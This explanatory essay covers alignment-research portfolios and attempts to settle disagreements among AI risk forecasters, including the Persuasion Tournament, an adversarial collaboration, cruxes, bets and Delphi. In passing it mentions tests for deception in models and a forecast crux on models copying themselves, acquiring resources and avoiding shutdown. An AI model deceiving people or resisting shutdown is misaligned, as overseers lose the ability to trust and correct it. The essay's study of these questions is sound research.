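Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) proposed a way to work on alignment without first forecasting how hard it would be. It described three possibilities. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as human feedback are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, alignment takes a major scientific effort but is achievable. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so the most useful research would gather evidence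 of this and help persuade the world not to build one. Anthropic planned to do work that would help in each case and to adjust as it learned more.

One objection to a broad portfolio is that it leaves too few people on each approach. Suppose there are 30 researchers and three approaches, only one of which will suit the true level of difficulty. Suppose also that ten people working on the right approach have a 20% chance of success, and 30 people have a 45% chance. If the researchers split into three equal groups, ten of them are certain to be on the right approach, so the chance of success is 20%. If all 30 work on one approach, the chance is 45% multiplied by the probability that they chose the right one, which is better than splitting up only if that probability is above 44%. But if ten people are too few to achieve anything, splitting up has no chance of success and is the worst choice.

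The objection is therefore strongest for research that needs a large team or a lot of computing power, and weaker for work that would be useful whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. A good test for deception, for instance, could show that existing methods are enough, guide the search for better ones, or give a reason to stop.

Planning for several levels of difficulty avoids relying on a single answer, but it still requires forecasting, because someone has to decide how likely each level is in order to divide the money and staff. Adjusting the plan later may also be hard. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Low rates of deception in today's models, for example, would be compatible with both.

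## Attempts to settle disagreements between forecasters

People can disagree about AI for a long time when the same test results fit both an optimistic and a pessimistic view of it. Researchers have tried to settle such disagreements with tournaments, structured debates, bets and joint statements. Most of these attempts covered the risk from advanced AI as well as when it will arrive, and few participants changed their minds much.

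### Why informed people disagree

Some disagreements come only from different definitions of AGI. But Sarma and colleagues point out that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

The evidence is also incomplete. AI companies hold the best data on how much AI speeds up AI research, so outsiders depend on what staff tell them, and staff's impressions can be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Forecasters who rely on programmers' impressions will draw a different conclusion from those who rely on measured times.

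Forecasters who agree about the evidence can still disagree about what happens next. Some expect AI that can do AI research to compress years of progress into months. Others expect a decade or more to pass between automated research and AI far beyond human ability, because progress also needs hardware, data and new theories that AI cannot quickly supply. Forecasters also disagree about how fast the economy would change. Someone can expect human-level software by 2030 and still think that factories, laws and habits will take decades to adapt, as they did to electricity.

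Forecasts may depend more on intuition than on the arguments forecasters discuss. Muehlhauser complained in 2016 that almost no forecaster explained their reasoning in enough detail for others to find the number on which they differed. In conversation he could sometimes identify an apparent reason for a disagreement, such as how much to learn from AI's past failed forecasts, or how to extrapolate from decades in which the field had little money. But when he seemed to change someone's mind about such a point, their forecast date rarely changed. He suspected that the date had never depended on the points they discussed, and that this might be true of his own forecasts too.

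This is one person's recollection of some conversations. Sound reasoning can also leave a date almost unchanged. If an estimate averages five equally weighted lines of evidence, and a correction moves one of them by ten years, the estimate should move by only two years. However, someone who accepts several corrections in the same direction should end up with a noticeably different date.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

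In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes lasting disagreement look strange. Two people who start with the same probabilities, called priors, and update them rationally on whatever they learn must have identical estimates if those estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

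Surprisingly, they can reach agreement by exchanging only their estimates, without describing their evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben both start by giving an event odds of 1 to 1. Each then sees an independent piece of evidence. Ann's multiplies the odds by four, so she gives the event 80%. Ben's halves them, so he gives it 33%. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, because they know where the other started. Both then calculate

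1 × 4 × ½ = 2,

which is odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

Suppose instead that Ben had started with odds of 1 to 99. After they share everything, Ann is still at 67%, but Ben's odds are 2 to 99, or about 2%. They remain far apart even though they have the same evidence and have made no mistakes. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on groups whose members can each act alone, calls the assumption of identical priors especially problematic and adds that it can be hard to make honest estimates common knowledge.

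Forecasters of AI don't meet these conditions. Their priors differ, and even a single forecaster, Davidson, considered a tenfold range of starting probabilities for AGI plausible. They aren't perfectly rational either, since rewording a survey question can shift the dates they predict by decades. They may not know what their opponents think, although a tournament in 2022 paid them to find out.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

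From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The experts included AI researchers, biologists and people who study existential risks in general.

The Persuasion Tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of either superforecasters or experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and made their final forecasts. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

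Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The institute scored short-range forecasts against what happened, but on long-range questions, such as those about 2100, it rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. This gave them a reason to learn each other's views, but it did not reward anyone for being right when everyone else was wrong.

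The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. These gaps remained after four months of discussion in which neither side materially moved the other, despite incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

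Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where they could not soon be proved wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. This is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased person who thinks that only much more powerful AI will be dangerous would forecast the same way. But the most worried participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts for AI would be. This is harder to explain without bias, and it shows that participants did not all know each other's forecasts, even in a tournament designed to reveal them.

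### Eight weeks of argument

Critics thought the tournament had not given the arguments about AI a fair chance. AI was one topic among many, and some superforecasters might never have seen the strongest case for concern. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others with a good knowledge of AI. Most came recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or by people in the wider effective altruism movement.

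The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might settle their disagreement. The sceptics also read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one group from Google DeepMind.

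Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, but much of this had little to do with the debate. The project began just after GPT-4 came out. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had responded to AI more strongly than they expected.

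At the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so the disagreement was probably not caused by misunderstanding. However, a person can repeat an argument accurately without having seriously considered that it might be right.

Rosenberg and colleagues found deeper differences in the groups' starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. These starting points are like Ann's and Ben's different priors, so more discussion of the same evidence would not necessarily remove the disagreement.

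The study was small and chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it is weak evidence of how people with moderate views respond to argument. Adversarial collaborations in science seem to change more minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scientists who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. But scientists can often run an experiment together and see the result within months, which forecasters who disagree about 2100 cannot do.

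### Risk and timing

A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 combines a forecast of when AI will become powerful with a judgement about what it will do. The institute asked about these separately:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Economic growth exceeds 15% in a single year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
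| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would match or beat people at most mental work this century, but their dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to displace humans, and that many tasks would still require people. The two groups could therefore have agreed on a date for AGI and still disagreed by centuries about when AI would displace humans.

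The sceptics and the concerned group gave much closer answers about the risk of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The sceptics spread the risk fairly evenly over the whole period, whereas the concerned group put most of it before 2100. Their disagreement about the danger of AI is therefore partly about timing.

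The study's main lesson for timing forecasts is that people can understand each other's arguments and still keep their long-range estimates. The exact size of the gap between their risk estimates does not apply to timing, because those estimates also depend on views about how AI would behave and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

### How a crux can widen a disagreement

A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's view on a larger question. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The participants then spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four. They gave the probability that the crux event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did.

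Suppose that A gives some outcome a 20% chance and B gives it 1%, and that they would respond to a crux event as follows:

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If the event happens | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points |
| If it does not | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

If the event happens, both become more worried. The difference between their probabilities grows, but the ratio of A's probability to B's falls from 20 to about five and a half. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a crux appears to have reduced a disagreement.

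The figures also imply how likely each person thinks the event is, because today's estimate must equal the average of the two possible future ones. For A, 20% is halfway between 10% and 30%, so A must give the event a 50% chance. B must give it 10%. On A's probability the expected gap after the answer is

0.5 × 24.5 + 0.5 × 9.5 = 17 points,

and on B's it is 11 points. If A and B had agreed about how likely the event was, the expected gap would have stayed at 19, provided that A remained the more worried of the two. Both of their estimates would be expected to stay where they were on average, and so would the difference. For a crux to bring people closer on average in this sense, they must already disagree about something in the near future.

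The best crux in the study was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. For a typical pair with one person from each side, the gap would widen from 22.7 percentage points to 30.3 if the answer was yes and narrow to 19.2 if it was no. On average, the answer would narrow the gap by about one point, mainly because the concerned person would become a little less worried if it was no.

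Another question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, but otherwise that group would become more worried. The median sceptic would not change their estimate either way, so the question would be expected to push the groups apart. Sceptics learned more from a question about whether other superforecasters would change their minds. Both groups were evidently waiting for people they already trusted to revise their views, which could delay their response to new evidence if those people were waiting too.

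Some popular indicators were of no use to the typical member of either group in judging the risk, including whether American economic growth would average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. By the participants' own account, then, this figure would not help a government find out which side was right.

There are two reasons to interpret the small effects cautiously. First, a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect to be much more worried soon, because a 10% chance of moving to 1% would account for the whole 0.1%. Second, the forecasts were unstable. The concerned group's median for the METR question was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the longer one, a difference that could easily obscure an expected narrowing of one point.

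A combination of cruxes might explain more of the disagreement than any single one, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a method better suited to combinations. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions, and arranged these in simplified networks so that a forecaster can say how much a later answer would matter given the earlier ones.

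### Dialogues, bets and joint statements

In late 2021, MIRI published long written dialogues between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, which would give people some warning. Yudkowsky thought AI might have fairly modest economic effects until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

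Neither man gave up his view. They also struggled to agree on a bet, because their theories predicted much the same events over the next few years. The dialogues led to their forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad. The result modestly favoured Yudkowsky but left most of the dispute unresolved.

Public bets make people state their terms in advance. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, listed ten tasks for AI, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

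At these odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even on average. The bet therefore suggests that he was very confident, assuming he cared about the money and not mainly the publicity. It reveals much less about Marcus, who could expect to gain even if he gave Brundage a 90% chance of winning. The result will also be a crude measure of who understood AI better, because Marcus will win outright even if AI can do seven of the tasks.

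In April 2025, the same month that *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI would change society gradually, as electricity did. That November, writers from both sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, which would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably soon be easy for AI, but that it might keep failing at everyday tasks.

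The joint statement did not settle when strong AGI would arrive, and it gave no probabilities from before and after the discussion, so readers can't tell whether anyone changed their forecast. It achieved more on practical matters. The participants agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI companies should be more transparent, and that governments needed staff who could follow the companies' work. People can often agree on such steps even when their forecasts differ widely. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, for example, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

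### Agreement without accuracy

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is much better at producing agreement. Experts answer a question anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers over several rounds. In an early experiment, published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their final ones from 167 to 360, but nobody has been able to check whether the final answers were more accurate.

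Delphi often helps on questions with known answers. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people working separately in 12 of 16 studies, and less accurate in two. In 2016, Muehlhauser suggested trying the method on the timing of human-level AI, with both people who had studied that question for years and AI scientists who had given very different dates. The review is only weak evidence that this would work, because researchers have not tested the method on forecasts anywhere near that far ahead.

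Other kinds of exchange can make answers more alike without making them more accurate. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate figures such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. When students saw one another's estimates, their answers converged and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

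The Brier score can make such convergence look like progress. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is each person's probability, *p̄* is the group's average and *x* is the outcome (1 or 0), then

average of (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*)² = (*p̄* − *x*)² + average of (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p̄*)².

The left side is the average of the members' scores, and the last term measures how far the members disagree. Suppose one person gives an event 80%, another gives it 20%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.64, with an average of 0.34. If both had moved to 50%, each would have scored 0.25, so their average score would have improved even though the group's average forecast stayed at 50%. If the person at 20% had won the other over, both would have scored 0.64.

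In the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so if the two groups had compromised on a date in between, they would still have been wrong by more than five years.

Only results can show which group forecasts better. The institute's follow-up study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored forecasts on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall. These results give no reason to prefer one group's forecasts for 2100 over the other's.

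Unresolved disagreement can be valuable to people who use the forecasts, because pressure to agree can make forecasters' errors more alike, so that they no longer cancel out. It therefore makes sense to record each person's forecast before discussion and keep it alongside the later one.
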